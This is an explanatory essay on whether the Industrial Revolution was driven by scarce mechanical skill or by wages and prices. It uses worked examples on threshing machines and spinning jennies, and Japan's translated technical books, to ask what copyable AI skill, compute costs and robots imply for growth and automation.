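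Caprettini goes further and suggests that war may explain why Britain industrialized first. Britain fought in about one year out of three during the eighteenth century, so similar shortages could have encouraged mechanization long before 1793. This claim is much more speculative. France was on the other side in most of those wars and also had to recruit soldiers. Caprettini notes that Napoleon's Grande Armée was only about a third as large, relative to population, as Britain's forces, but the Grande Armée was only part of the French army. Without a fuller comparison for the earlier wars, the argument does little to explain Britain's lead.

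### How scarce labour and skill reinforce each other

Voth and colleagues also examined whether places with mechanics adopted more machines. They used apprenticeship tax records to find where wheelwrights, blacksmiths, watchmakers and similar craftsmen had trained between 1710 and 1791, before the wars began. Places where at least one had trained did adopt more machines, and recruitment had a larger effect on adoption there than elsewhere.

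A farmer's decision shows why this might happen. Let L be the number of days of work a machine would save in a year if it never broke down, q the share of the time it actually works, w the daily wage and c the yearly cost of owning it. Then

*yearly gain = q × w × L − c.*

A one-penny wage rise adds q × L pence to the gain, so the same rise adds more where q is higher. Good mechanics raise q by building the machine well and repairing it quickly. Suppose a threshing machine could save 100 days of work a year. The table uses made-up numbers to show what it would save in wages.

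| Daily wage | No mechanic nearby: machine works 60 per cent of the time | Mechanic nearby: machine works 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 pence | £6.00 | £9.00 |
| 30 pence | £7.50 | £11.25 |

If the machine costs £10 a year, the farmer buys it only where the wage is 30 pence and there is a mechanic nearby. Dear labour and skill are complements in this case, so someone who studied only places lacking one of them would conclude that the other had no effect.

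High wages and a ready supply of mechanics do not always reinforce each other. If the machine cost £7 a year, either a high wage or a mechanic would be enough to justify it, and having both would not lead to more purchases. Evidence is therefore needed to show whether the two reinforced each other in the early nineteenth century.

The threshing machine probably needed good workmanship. According to a comment on *The Last Crusade*, which draws on the history of the machine by The Roots of Progress, it had to be both powerful and delicate, unlike a loom, which needs little force, or a flour mill, which needs little delicacy. A badly made threshing machine therefore soon became unreliable. Some of its inventors had been millwrights.

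The evidence for this interaction is weaker than the evidence for recruitment. Voth and colleagues could use deep water as something close to a natural experiment for labour, but they had nothing similar for mechanics. A place that had trained a watchmaker before 1791 may also have had richer farmers, better roads or a busier market town, any of which could have helped people respond to a shortage. The 2022 version described a synergy and reported that machines improved faster where shortages had encouraged adoption. The abstract of the 2026 version is more cautious, which seems right. It does not mention the improvement and says only that the effect of scarcity "appears to be larger" where skills were abundant.

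### Why mills could go where labour was cheap

Scarce labour could have encouraged the use of machines on farms even though cheap labour attracted them in textiles, because a cotton merchant who found labour too expensive in one county could set up in another. A farmer could not move his fields, so if he lost his labourers to the navy, he had to pay more, buy a machine or leave some of the work undone.

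The earlier spinning example shows how this fits with Allen's account. In that example, the spinning takes 180 days of work on a wheel, or 60 days and £3 of equipment with a machine. Suppose wages are 8 pence a day in a southern English county, 7 pence in a northern one and 5 pence in France.

| Place | Cost with a wheel | Cost with a machine | Saving from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England | £6.00 | £5.00 | £1.00 |
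| Northern England | £5.25 | £4.75 | £0.50 |
| France | £3.75 | £4.25 | −£0.50 |

The machine saves the most in southern England, where labour costs the most. But a northern mill produces cheaper yarn and will undersell a southern mill if they share a market. In France the machine does not pay. So if tariffs and transport costs keep French yarn out of England, mechanized spinning will begin in England, where wages are higher than in France, and grow in the north, where they are lower than in the rest of the country.

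So the negative wage elasticity is compatible with Allen's explanation of why Britain led, but it counts against a simpler version of his argument, in which each employer mechanized because his own workers were expensive. The northern mill owner in the example has less to gain from the machine than the southern one. Allen's explanation requires that English wages were high enough everywhere for the machine to be profitable, and the county study does not test whether they were.

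Skill strengthens the north's advantage. If northern mechanics could supply and maintain the same equipment for £2.50 instead of £3, yarn from the northern mill would cost £4.25, and the mill's cost advantage over the southern mill would grow from £0.25 to £0.75. A southern county with cheap labour but no mechanics would gain much less from its low wages. This fits the finding that low wages and skill both predict the growth of textiles.

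Labour in the north had once been cheap, but by the 1830s wages in the textile counties were among the highest in England. A Lancashire manufacturer considering a self-acting mule then had both expensive workers and plenty of mechanics, so we would expect him to buy it under either explanation.

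## If skill could be copied at once, what would each account predict?

Suppose a cotton merchant in Rouen in 1775 could have made unlimited copies of John Kay, the watchmaker who helped Arkwright, paying only for each copy's food. Copyable AI skill would work in much the same way, with computing power in place of food. If the skill-supply account is right and France lacked mechanics, the merchant could soon have had mills as good as Lancashire's. If the factor-price account is right and French prices made the machines unprofitable, the copies would have had little work to do.

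Both predictions need qualifying, because the supply of mechanics affects some of the prices in Allen's calculation, and a country with unlimited mechanics would run short of something else.

### If mechanics were the bottleneck

On the skill account, copying would spare a country with few masters the decades it needed to train enough mechanics. It would also solve the problem of tacit skill, provided the copy could do the work and not just describe it. Every French ironworks could have had someone with William Wilkinson's skill to build its furnaces.

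Progress would speed up, but not necessarily for long. In Kelly and colleagues' model, copying would raise artisans' skill (S), and the technology in use (A) would begin to catch up with the best that existing knowledge allows (F). If F and S then stayed fixed, their equation implies that progress would stop at

*A = F × S^(b/a),*

where a and b are the exponents on the gap and on skill. If a and b are equal, doubling S eventually doubles A, and after that nothing improves. The feedback from output to skill would prolong the rise. But a lasting takeoff needs F to rise too, and mechanics who only build and repair machines do little to raise it. Copied scientists might.

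The mechanics would also have needed tools and materials. French workshops imported their good files, and a thousand copies of Kay would have needed a thousand sets of files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that do AI research.

In that setting, an input limits progress if other inputs cannot easily replace it. The possible limits are human labour, data, and the computing power needed to train models, run them and test new ideas. Some researchers think data will not be a limit, because most improvements in algorithms let models learn more from the same data.

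### If prices were the obstacle

The French already had the jenny and hardly used it, so more inventors like Hargreaves would not have helped them. Allen makes a similar point about Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam tractor, which the French government paid for. It was technically ahead of its time, but nobody could use it profitably at French prices.

Even on Allen's account, free invention would have some effect. If development costs nothing, a machine is worth developing even if it would benefit only a few users. That would have helped Philadelphia, where the jenny would have been profitable but nobody invented it. It might also have brought the jenny to England decades sooner, since Allen's later estimates imply that it would have been profitable there from about 1700. The factor-price account therefore predicts that copying inventors would bring forward machines that prices already favoured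 but have little effect on others.

Inventors could also keep improving a machine until it was profitable even where wages were low, as British engineers eventually did. Copying skill would help them reach that point sooner if they could work out the improvements in advance. It would help less if improvements come mainly from using machines, as Allen assumes, because inventors in a country with few machines would have little to learn from.

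### The jenny at other prices

The plain factor-price answer goes wrong because mechanics can change a machine's price as well as its design. The table is an illustration that does not come from Allen, but it keeps his formula and central assumptions, including upkeep at 10 per cent of the jenny's price. It changes only the jenny's price and the spinner's wage.

| What copied skill does | Country | Return before | Return after |
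|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the design free | France | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Halves the price of a jenny | France | 2.5% | about 31% |
| Halves a spinner's wage | England | 38% | about 8% |
| Halves both the price and the wage | England | 38% | 38% |

Free invention would not affect a Frenchwoman's decision to buy a spinning jenny, because she does not consider development costs. But if mechanics could have built the jenny for half as much, it would have been an excellent purchase even at the same French wage.

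However, Allen estimates the general cost of capital goods as the geometric average of labour and materials prices, weighted equally. By that rule, labour costs in machine-making would have had to fall by three-quarters to halve the machine's price. A fall in labour costs of about half would have been enough to raise the French return to Allen's threshold of 15 per cent.

Good mechanics could also have made the jenny last longer. If they had doubled its life to twenty years and halved its upkeep without lowering its price, the French return would have been about 15.5 per cent, as long as nothing better replaced it in the meantime. If they had instead improved the design at the same price, the jenny would have had to multiply a woman's hourly output more than fourteenfold to return 15 per cent in France, on Allen's assumption that she spins no more yarn in total than before.

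In the English rows, copied workers could make the jenny less profitable by lowering wages. If they can spin, they compete with the women whom the jenny replaces, and halving those women's wages would raise the price of a jenny from 134 to 269 days' wages. If they compete with everyone, including the people who make jennies, Allen's rule implies that halving all wages would cut the machine's price by about 29 per cent. The English return would then fall to 21.5 per cent, which is still enough to justify buying a jenny.

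Copied spinners would produce more yarn at once, so the country would not be poorer even though jennies brought a lower return. But cheap copied labour might remove the reason to mechanize, and with it the improvements that came from using machines, so technological progress could slow later.

### Designers, builders and substitutes

The effect of copyable skill depends on whether it is used to design machines, build them, or do the work that machines would otherwise take over. Writers on AI often discuss only one of these uses.

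Walker Hanlon makes the best historical case for the importance of designers. In the mid-eighteenth century, most people who patented machines were manufacturers improving their own trade. From about the 1770s, some Britons began to specialize in design, making a living by selling patents or forming partnerships with businessmen. They called themselves engineers, and Hanlon finds from patent records that they produced more and better inventions than the older kind of inventor. By the mid-nineteenth century, they were the largest group of British inventors. In his model, this kind of change in how people develop technology can move an economy onto a faster growth path.

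If Hanlon is right, copying designers' skills could do more than the jenny example suggests, because it would affect the whole flow of inventions and not just one machine. But people can design machines for a living only where there are enough buyers, so Britain's engineers may have been partly a result of the demand for machinery.

Mokyr stresses that designers also depend on people who can make their designs work. The economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans similarly warn, in an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes, that an AI's solution may be "persuasive on paper but fail in production" because of poor data or human factors, so organizations will have to run trials and share what they learn. They also expect that the supply of genius-level AI may at first exceed what businesses know how to use.

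*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models which jobs the copied geniuses would do. In the model, each question lies at a distance d from existing knowledge. An ordinary worker extrapolates from that knowledge, giving an answer worth 1 − d/q, or nothing once d exceeds q. A genius works out an answer from scratch, and that answer is worth 1 − ηd², where η measures how fast the effort grows with distance.

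Suppose q is 0.25 and η is 2. On a question at a distance of 0.05, a genius adds about 0.2 to what an ordinary worker would achieve. The genius adds 0.875 at 0.25, where the ordinary worker becomes useless, and 0.5 at 0.5. A manager with few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions just beyond what ordinary workers can answer, rather than to the most distant ones.

When AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses move to the more distant questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. If AI later becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, it may displace ordinary workers completely. This account is useful for predicting who would do what, but we cannot use it to predict whether growth would take off, because it takes the supply of questions as given and leaves out the cost of building anything.

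Whether AI helps workers or replaces them also depends on whether it can act alone. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model an economy in which some people do routine work and others, the problem-solvers, help them when they get stuck. AI that can work alone but knows only as much as a routine worker pushes people towards problem-solving. More advanced AI pushes some of the problem-solvers back into routine work. AI that can only give advice competes with the problem-solvers and leaves the routine work to people.

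In a cotton town, an adviser of that last kind could have told a carpenter how to make a better jenny but could not have spun yarn. It would have lowered the price of machines without lowering spinners' wages, the combination most favourable to mechanization in Allen's formula.

### When AI is itself the labour-saving machine

An AI system that does a job from start to finish is both skill and machine, which the jenny example treats as separate. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyses an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the recipe for turning computing power, or "compute", into work of any kind. Anyone can reuse the recipe, but compute remains scarce. Where physical work matters, he treats the scarce input as a bundle of compute and energy.

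If a task takes α units of compute, replacing a worker pays when

*wage for the task > α × price of compute.*

This is Allen's comparison again, with compute in place of the jenny. If an hour's work takes 5 units of compute at $3 each, automating it costs $15. An employer who pays $30 an hour will automate the job, and one who pays $10 will not. If better software cuts the requirement to 3 units, the cost falls to $9 and both employers will automate. High-wage countries would again mechanize first, and low-wage countries would follow once the technology had improved. But people can rent compute from a distance, so its price need not vary as much between countries as the price of a jenny did.

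Restrepo describes two ways automation could proceed. If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, businesses automate each task as soon as someone discovers how, and wages can rise or fall suddenly. If the software exists but compute is scarce, businesses automate gradually, as compute becomes cheap enough. The skill account resembles the first case, because know-how is the obstacle in both, and the factor-price account resembles the second.

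In the long run, Restrepo finds, all the work that growth depends on becomes automated, and output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does scientific research, growth is faster:

*growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β),*

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 per cent a year. By historical standards this would be an enormous takeoff, but the growth rate does not keep rising unless the growth of compute does too. As Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, sum up the argument, compute replaces human labour as the source of growth.

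People would still earn wages in this economy, because a person who does a job frees the compute that would otherwise do it. Restrepo shows that total wages would be higher than before AGI if compute and human skill were the only scarce inputs. But wages would stop rising with output, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero.

The weak point for predicting a takeoff is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, although somebody has to build the chips, power stations and data centres. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) keeps his framework but adds physical tasks that AI may be unable to do. If even one essential task is impossible to automate, human labour remains necessary however much compute there is. If compute is limited, an essential task that is very costly to automate has the same effect. Fitting and repairing machines on site could be such a task,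 in which case human mechanics would become the bottleneck again.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more optimistic about physical work in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that human-level AI with dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, and that robots could then build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. They expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots. These robots would correspond to copied builders in the jenny example, and would lower the price of machines, including more robots.

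### When inventors try to save compute

If AI made skilled work cheap, the expensive inputs would be compute and energy, and Allen's reasoning suggests that inventors would try to use less of them. Cornish mine engineers did something similar when they developed steam engines that burned less coal.

The AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu thinks this has been happening for years. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that many of the most important recent advances in AI were ways of using hardware better. His examples include the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which lets a model use many processors in parallel.

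Using compute more efficiently does not necessarily make it less scarce. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that as AI becomes cheaper, developers choose designs that use more compute, and demand grows by a larger proportion than the price falls. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after W. S. Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. If new software halves the compute needed for each task and people then run three times as many tasks, total use rises by half.

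The comparison with coal fails in one respect, because a more efficient steam engine could not design its successor. Software that halves the compute an AI researcher needs lets the same data centre run twice as many AI researchers, who can look for further savings. Patel put this argument to Besiroglu and his colleague Ege Erdil. Besiroglu replied that testing new ideas also takes compute, and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Even if testing were no obstacle, he considers the evidence ambiguous on whether progress would accelerate.

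### If scarce labour and skill are complements

Voth and colleagues found signs that a shortage of farm workers did more to encourage the use of machines where mechanics were plentiful. If that is generally true, copying skill would have the largest effect where labour is already expensive. In the earlier threshing example, a nearby mechanic was worth £3 a year to a farmer who paid workers 24 pence a day and £3.75 to one who paid 30 pence.

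Britain could lead through skill only while other countries lacked it. If every country could have the same mechanics at once, differences in wages, energy prices and the cost of equipment would decide which countries used machines first. So even if the skill account explains Britain's lead, the factor-price account could better predict where copyable skill would be used.

But the two conditions could work against each other if the copied skill also replaced ordinary workers. Suppose it raised the threshing machine's working time from 60 to 90 per cent and cut the daily wage from 24 pence to 12. The machine would then save £4.50 a year in wages instead of £6, so the farmer would have less reason to buy it than when he had no mechanic.

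Nobody knows how strongly these inputs depend on one another with AI. As Besiroglu points out, businesses rarely expand one input enormously while holding the others fixed, so there is little to measure. The wartime shortage in Britain is only indirect evidence, because it made labour scarcer, whereas copying would make skill more abundant.

### Is intelligence what holds growth back?

Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek write in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI* that human intelligence is the bottleneck in today's economy and that AI may make it abundant. Brynjolfsson had earlier taken a different view, arguing with Benzell in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius* that digital technology makes ordinary labour and capital cheap to reproduce, while a third input, "genius", becomes scarce because it cannot be copied. In both arguments exceptional ability is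 the scarce input, much as the best mechanics are in Mokyr's account.

Erdil and Besiroglu disagree, although they are not sceptical about AI. They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". He says power did increase dramatically, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and these changes may have mattered as much.

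Erdil gives the example of the light bulb. The idea of heating something until it glows was simple, but Thomas Edison had to test many filaments to find one that lasted. Since American homes had no electricity, he also had to build power stations and lay cables. More intelligence might have shortened the search for a filament, but Edison would still have needed copper for the cables.

Erdil and Besiroglu think AI can cause a takeoff. They expect growth of 30 per cent a year or more, because AI would enlarge the workforce while investment enlarged the stock of machines. Erdil says that people are a crucial bottleneck today, both as workers and as discoverers. But he and Besiroglu reject the idea that better reasoning alone would be enough. This puts them closer to the skill account, since Kelly and colleagues also stress skilled work, tools and materials over ideas.

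The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* is more doubtful about ideas as a source of growth. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. One explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. For instance, the number of transistors on a chip still doubles every two years, but this takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If this explanation is right, millions of AI researchers are an obvious remedy.

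The article gives more weight to newer research by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who find that American firms get at least as many ideas per dollar as they used to, and that ideas still help firms grow. Something else is slowing the growth of all firms, perhaps regulation, an ageing population or the slow spread of ideas between firms. The article concludes that a flood of AI-generated ideas might not produce a boom. But if ideas help firms as much as before, many more of them should raise growth, even if whatever is slowing firms persists. The research is better evidence that ideas did not cause the slowdown than that more ideas would be useless.

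In 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith wrote in his newsletter Noahpinion that AGI "is certainly here" but that the world "remains much the same". Erdil and Besiroglu's argument would explain this, and so would Restrepo's distinction between knowing how to automate a job and having enough compute to make it worthwhile. The skill account also allows for a delay, because even with unlimited copies of Kay, the merchant in Rouen would have needed time to build his first mill.

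## Is AI skill the kind that was scarce, and what is scarce now?

The imaginary copies of John Kay could both design the gears of a water frame and cut them. AI in 2026 is far better at designing parts than at making them. It writes software, proves theorems and draws up plans, but a mill owner would still have to hire a person to file a roller accurately. Its skill is closer to that of Hanlon's engineers, who designed machines for a living, than to that of the workmen who built them.

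In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to automate mental work before manual work. They argue that the most important mental tasks, such as AI research, are less varied than manual ones, and that tasks done entirely on a computer avoid physical complications. Office workers also produce documents and meeting notes that an AI system can learn from, whereas recording physical work is expensive. In its forecast *AI in 2030*, the research group Epoch AI likewise expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance less than the digital parts by 2030.

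Tacit skill is a different problem for AI than it was for the French, because AI is short of recordings to learn from. A puddler could not explain what he did, so nobody could learn it from a book. An AI system learns from examples, so in principle it could learn puddling without an explanation, given enough recordings of puddlers. But most trades have few recordings of skilled work, and a camera would not capture the drag of the iron on the puddler's bar.

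Even office work includes things that tests do not measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its index of AI capabilities. One small organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that some of what makes an employee useful is still hard for AI to reproduce.

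### Could AI lend its skill to human hands?

AI might not need robots to do physical work if it could direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing phones or other sensors while an AI system watches, advises each of them and coordinates them on large projects. This requires no advance in robotics, so they expect it to come before fully automated factories. They estimate it could raise physical output about tenfold.

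| Source of the gain | Assumed gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce about 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 times | Firms well above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose office work AI has taken over move to manual jobs |

The three gains multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. The numbers come from existing differences between workers and between firms, not from trials of AI-directed work, and the estimate assumes that good advice could remove most of those differences. Some firms are more productive because they have better equipment, so Davidson and Hadshar assume a smaller improvement for firms, relative to the spread, than for workers. But good firms tend to employ good workers, so multiplying the first two gains probably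 counts some ability twice. The third gain would require far more tools and workplaces, since twice as many people sharing the same equipment would not produce twice as much.

If nobody changed jobs, the low ends of the two ranges would give a gain of 2.7 times and the high ends a gain of 7 times. Even 2.7 times is close to a spinner's gain from the jenny, and it would apply to many more trades.

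AI advice could relieve a shortage of mechanics only to the extent that advice can convey their skill. An adviser that could see and hear an engine might tell a novice which valve was leaking, and finding the fault is often the hard part of a repair. It would be less useful for filing a rod straight, because the novice already knows what the result should look like. AI advice would therefore probably turn competent carpenters into passable repairmen sooner than it would turn anyone into a toolmaker as skilled as Henry Maudslay.

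Davidson and Hadshar think manual wages might rise during this phase, because AI would do the mental work and people would still be needed for the rest. Manual wages might instead fall if enough former office workers took manual jobs.

### What a robot costs in wages

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply with a calculation much like Allen's for the jenny. They imagine a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do every physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot would work day and night, which would triple its output, and AI direction would make it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. It would therefore do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months.

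The robot would take much longer to pay for itself where labour is cheap. If workers earned $4,000 a year, it would take 50 months, not counting upkeep. A country with high manual wages would therefore have much more reason to buy the first robots, as the factor-price account predicts.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double, and both give about a year. The first starts from a figure of five months. Robots would eventually need new factories, which lengthens the time to between one and two years, but AI could shorten it by replacing the human planning that makes up part of a robot's cost. The second method starts from American manufacturing, which has about $2 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value it produces in a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

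Both calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they don't predict when robots will become that dexterous. They show that manual skill would remain harder to copy even then. A company that has trained an AI system can run millions of copies at once, but Davidson and Hadshar expect it to take years to manufacture millions of robots. When they wrote in 2025, manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

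### When Japan made technical knowledge cheap

Japan is a case in which technical knowledge suddenly became much easier to copy. It opened to Western trade in 1858 and overthrew its old government in 1868, but manufactures were still only about a fifth of its exports in 1883. By 1896 they were about 60 per cent. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that the change came when Japanese people could read about modern industry in their own language.

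In 1870, by one count of library catalogues, 84 per cent of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese did not have words for the steam engine or the telegraph. Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first modern cotton mill, began with an English book he could not read. Translating it into Dutch, which he could read, took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord Shimazu Nariakira hired him as a technical adviser.

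Japan's government paid for dictionaries that gave every translator the same new words, such as *denshin*, or "electric message", for the telegraph. It also employed at least 74 per cent of the people known to have translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890. By 1890, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

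If the books mattered, Japan should have done best in the industries that had most to learn from Britain. To identify these industries, Juhász and colleagues compared the words in 460 English-language technical books with those in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They calculated

*similarity = (B · M) ÷ (|B| × |M|),*

where B and M are lists of numbers showing how prominent each word is in the patents and in an industry's manuals. The result is 1 if the two use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Textile yarn scored 0.146, while firewood and charcoal scored less than 0.01.

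Juhász and colleagues then compared these scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s. The table shows how much faster exports grew in an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher.

| Place | Difference in yearly export growth |
|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 percentage points |
| Countries speaking English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 percentage points |
| Other countries | −7.0 percentage points |

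In Japan, productivity also grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster in these industries. Countries with many technical books did better than those without, as Juhász and colleagues emphasize, but the effect in the European-language countries was close to zero, so most of the support for their argument comes from Japan. They suggest that Japan gained more because it had more to learn.

The timing also supports their argument. Between 1875 and 1880, Japanese exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn from Britain. The pattern reversed around 1890, just after the number of books had risen sharply, and the reversal was clear by 1895. Free trade and the change of government came too early to explain it. The result for Japan also holds when Juhász and colleagues leave out textiles or exports to the rest of Asia.

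### What the books left out

Besides using books, the Japanese government sent students abroad and hired 2,400 foreigners, who supplied 9,506 person-years of training and advice. One of its purchasing agents had advised buying a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, with each actual machine. Elementary schools enrolled 58 per cent of boys in 1879 and 91 per cent in 1890.

These policies make it harder to isolate the effect of the books. Better schooling is less of a problem, because the study compares industries within Japan and schooling should have helped most of them. But foreign instructors and newly trained engineers would have been most useful in the industries that used British technology, and their influence would also have grown during the 1880s. The study is therefore strong evidence that access to foreign know-how mattered, but weaker evidence that printed know-how was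 enough.

Juhász and colleagues conclude that written knowledge was necessary but not sufficient. They cite research by the economist Serguey Braguinsky on Japanese cotton mills in the 1890s, which found that mills with a college-educated engineer used more capital per worker and were more productive. Better mills may have hired engineers more easily, but the finding fits the idea that manuals are more useful to a business with someone who can apply them.

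China shows that making technical knowledge easier to obtain can achieve little by itself. The number of technical books in Chinese rose from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s. Yet income per person in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, and growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the delay on Mao's policies, including the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution.

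Japan's experience favours the skill account, at least in the broad sense that a lack of know-how can hold back a country that has every other reason to industrialize. Japan mechanized despite its low wages. But it did so a century after Arkwright, when cotton machinery had passed what Allen calls the tipping point and become profitable in low-wage countries too.

### How fast is AI skill getting cheaper?

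The price of a given level of AI skill is falling far faster than the cost of training a mechanic ever fell. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

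Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They fell fastest just after AI first reached a given score, and two years later the decline had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of only about threefold a year for a difficult mathematics test.

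Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One commenter on their article argued that finished work also requires repeated attempts, checking and human approval, and that the cost of all this is probably falling more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. Both objections seem reasonable, but only a very large correction would turn a 13-fold yearly fall into an ordinary one.

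AI skill also spreads quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced ones. Any particular ability will therefore probably spread from the leading country much sooner than British mechanics' skills did, so this kind of skill is unlikely to explain a long lead.

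### What limits the number of copies?

The chips that run AI are getting cheaper much more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, which is about 1.4-fold a year. If the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold in a year, the remaining ninefold must come from better software, more efficient use of the chips and competition between AI companies.

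Demand has grown even faster than these savings. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending was growing about fourfold a year. If it had spent all of this on the same level of performance while prices fell 13-fold a year, it could have bought about 52 times as much each year as the year before. But AI companies also spend heavily on training new models and running larger ones.

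Chip makers are trying to relieve the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first measure is a better guide to how many copies of an AI the hardware can run, because it also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Computing power, however, is unevenly distributed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These are only two sites, so the figure does not measure the gap between China and America. A company can copy a model much more easily than the data centre that runs it.

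This favours the factor-price account for predicting where businesses will use skill that can be copied, although companies without their own data centre can rent computing power from abroad.

### What Mokyr expects from AI

Mokyr is optimistic about AI but reluctant to predict its effects. In a November 2025 interview in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49*, he said that asking him about them would be like asking Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world. He did not expect AI to create abundance, but said he would be "quite happy" if it kept living standards from falling as societies dealt with climate change, government debt and ageing populations.

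A month later, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he compared AI to the telescope and the microscope. Artisans built those instruments, and scientists used them to see things nobody had seen before. If that comparison holds, then in the model he developed with Kelly and Ó Gráda, AI would raise F, the best technology that existing knowledge allows, and so would do more for long-run growth than copied mechanics could.

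Mokyr also said that AI's effects would depend largely on the people who used it. Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI* (2026) describes him as less worried about AI than about the social and political institutions around it.

Allen found that real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose (cited in an IMF article, 2025). If AI had the same effect, much of the gain might at first go to the owners of chips and machines. Stagnant wages would also give employers less reason to replace manual workers whom AI could not yet replace cheaply.

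Mokyr told Aventine that he worried about a shortage of workers rather than of jobs, because populations are ageing and people spend fewer hours at work over their lives. He had argued about a decade earlier that new technology would not cause lasting mass unemployment, and AI had not changed his mind. If he is right, manual labour will become more expensive while AI skill becomes cheaper. On Allen's account, we would then expect employers to invest heavily in robots.
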